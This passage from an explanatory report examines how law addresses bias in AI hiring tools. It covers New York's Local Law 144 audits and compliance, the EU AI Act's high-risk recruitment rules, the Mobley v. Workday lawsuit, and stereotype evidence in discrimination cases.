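Combining results across jobs can also hide a gap. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for engineering posts, and the tool selects 20 men and 10 women. Another 100 men and 100 women apply for nursing posts, and it selects 10 men and 20 women. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5, but across both jobs the tool selected 30 of 200 men and 30 of 200 women, a ratio of 1. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, cites Stanford research showing that a hiring tool can pass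 an audit in aggregate and still systematically screen people out.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the figure might help an applicant who sued under another law. The law also doesn't require auditors to test identical résumés under different names, which would help show whether a low ratio was unfair.

### How many employers comply

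Few employers have published audits. For a 2024 study, *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports for 18 and notices to candidates for 13.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer whose recruiters read a ranked list and then decide for themselves could conclude that the law doesn't apply. The rules therefore leave out much of the software discussed here, even though people in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues closely followed biased recommendations. Outsiders can't easily check an employer's conclusion, so they can't tell from the missing audits how many employers should have had one.

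The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but it seems to have been a weak deterrent. In December 2025 the New York state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

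### Recruitment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies AI systems for recruitment as high-risk, including software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. Because it covers job advertising, it applies earlier in the hiring process than the New York law, when people find out that a job exists. A system that performs only a narrow procedural task can be exempt from the classification, unless it profiles people, as tools that evaluate individual candidates normally do.

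The Act addresses bias mainly by regulating developers' data and procedures. Developers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. Under strict conditions, developers may process sensitive information, such as ethnicity, when they need it to find and correct bias. This eases the problem that an employer can't measure a gap between groups if it hasn't recorded who belongs to them.

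Employers who use a high-risk system must assign trained people to oversee it and tell candidates that they are using it. The Act also requires developers to design these systems for human oversight, which includes making overseers aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output. It does not specify an impact ratio or a pass mark.

Examining data is a sensible precaution against the problem at Amazon, where a tool learned from ten years of mostly male résumés, but it may not produce a fair shortlist. In the study by Steed and colleagues, balancing the biographies by gender hardly changed the classifier's gaps between men and women. A developer could carefully document such balancing and still sell a tool that overlooked female surgeons, unless its tests also compared the tool's results by gender.

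The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for recruitment systems. An employer who plans around the later date needs to confirm that the amendment is in force.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American lawsuit over hiring software began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, whose recruitment software many large employers use. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which draws on Reuters, he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and was rejected each time, sometimes within hours.

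The plaintiffs allege that the tools disproportionately harm Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They say Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing workforces, which would repeat the problem with Amazon's tool. Workday disputes this. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, which could act as a proxy for race. Morehouse is also one of the colleges Karvonen and Marks used in their tests of chat models.

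Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate impact claims proceed. On 16 May 2025 she preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claims, so that other applicants could be notified and join. More than 15,000 have joined. In its opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel expressly sets age claims aside. It accepts that disparate impact claims over age don't raise the same problems, because age, unlike race, is not a "suspect class" in constitutional law.

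Sellers reports that in June 2026 Lin also refused to dismiss a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability. Lin rejected Workday's argument that California law doesn't protect applicants outside the state, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. These rulings didn't decide whether the claims were true.

Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only job qualifications. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two court filings of 10 November, in which Workday describes itself as a vendor that made none of the hiring decisions. Workday also says that two different companies built the three disputed features and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. One feature compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits a vacancy,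 and the third finds past applicants for recruiters.

Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined the age collective. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. If the court accepts this description, these are serious weaknesses, because a disparate impact claim has to connect a particular practice with unequal results.

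Workday is less persuasive when it says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. Most applications fail, so applicants would report many rejections from both sets of employers whether or not the features were biased. BIN 1230 cites the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, when people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday and employers made about 27 million offers, roughly one for every 13 applications. A useful comparison would need each applicant group's selection rate with the feature on and off.

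A fast rejection suggests that no person read the application closely, but it could have come from an ordinary rule, such as a required licence, rather than an AI ranking.

No court has yet found Workday's software discriminatory. Lin is due to hear arguments on 9 March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action and whether the age collective should continue.

### When a portrayal counts by itself

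None of the claims against Workday concerns how its software portrays anyone, but a stereotype can still help prove discrimination. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), an accounting firm refused to make Ann Hopkins a partner after colleagues called her "macho" and one advised her to walk and dress more femininely. The Supreme Court treated these remarks as evidence that her sex had played a part in the decision. If a chat model rejected a woman and described her as too aggressive, her lawyer could similarly challenge the rejection and cite the description as evidence.

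Harassment law comes closer to treating a demeaning portrayal as a wrong in itself. A worker can bring a claim over severe or pervasive abuse without losing a job or pay, and the EEOC keeps systemic harassment among its priorities. But the law protects people from conditions they experience at work, so it would rarely help an applicant if a recruiter's software stereotyped her on a screen she never saw.

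Job advertisements can break the law before anyone applies. Title VII bans advertisements that indicate a preference for a group, such as one for "salesmen only," and the EEOC's plan also covers those that discourage people from applying because of a protected characteristic. Gaucher and colleagues found that masculine wording made jobs less appealing to women, but words like "dominant" state no preference for men, so a claim based on them alone would be difficult.

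European law has gone further for public statements. In *Feryn*, a director of a Belgian garage-door installer had said publicly that the company would not hire immigrants because customers didn't want them in their homes. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that this was direct discrimination, even though no rejected applicant had come forward. The Court reasoned that such a statement is likely to deter people from applying, so even here the harm is partly a lost opportunity. An employer whose recruitment chatbot told visitors that the company preferred men would face much the same argument. If the chatbot only illustrated every engineering job with a picture of a man, a claimant would find it much harder to show that the employer had announced whom it would hire.
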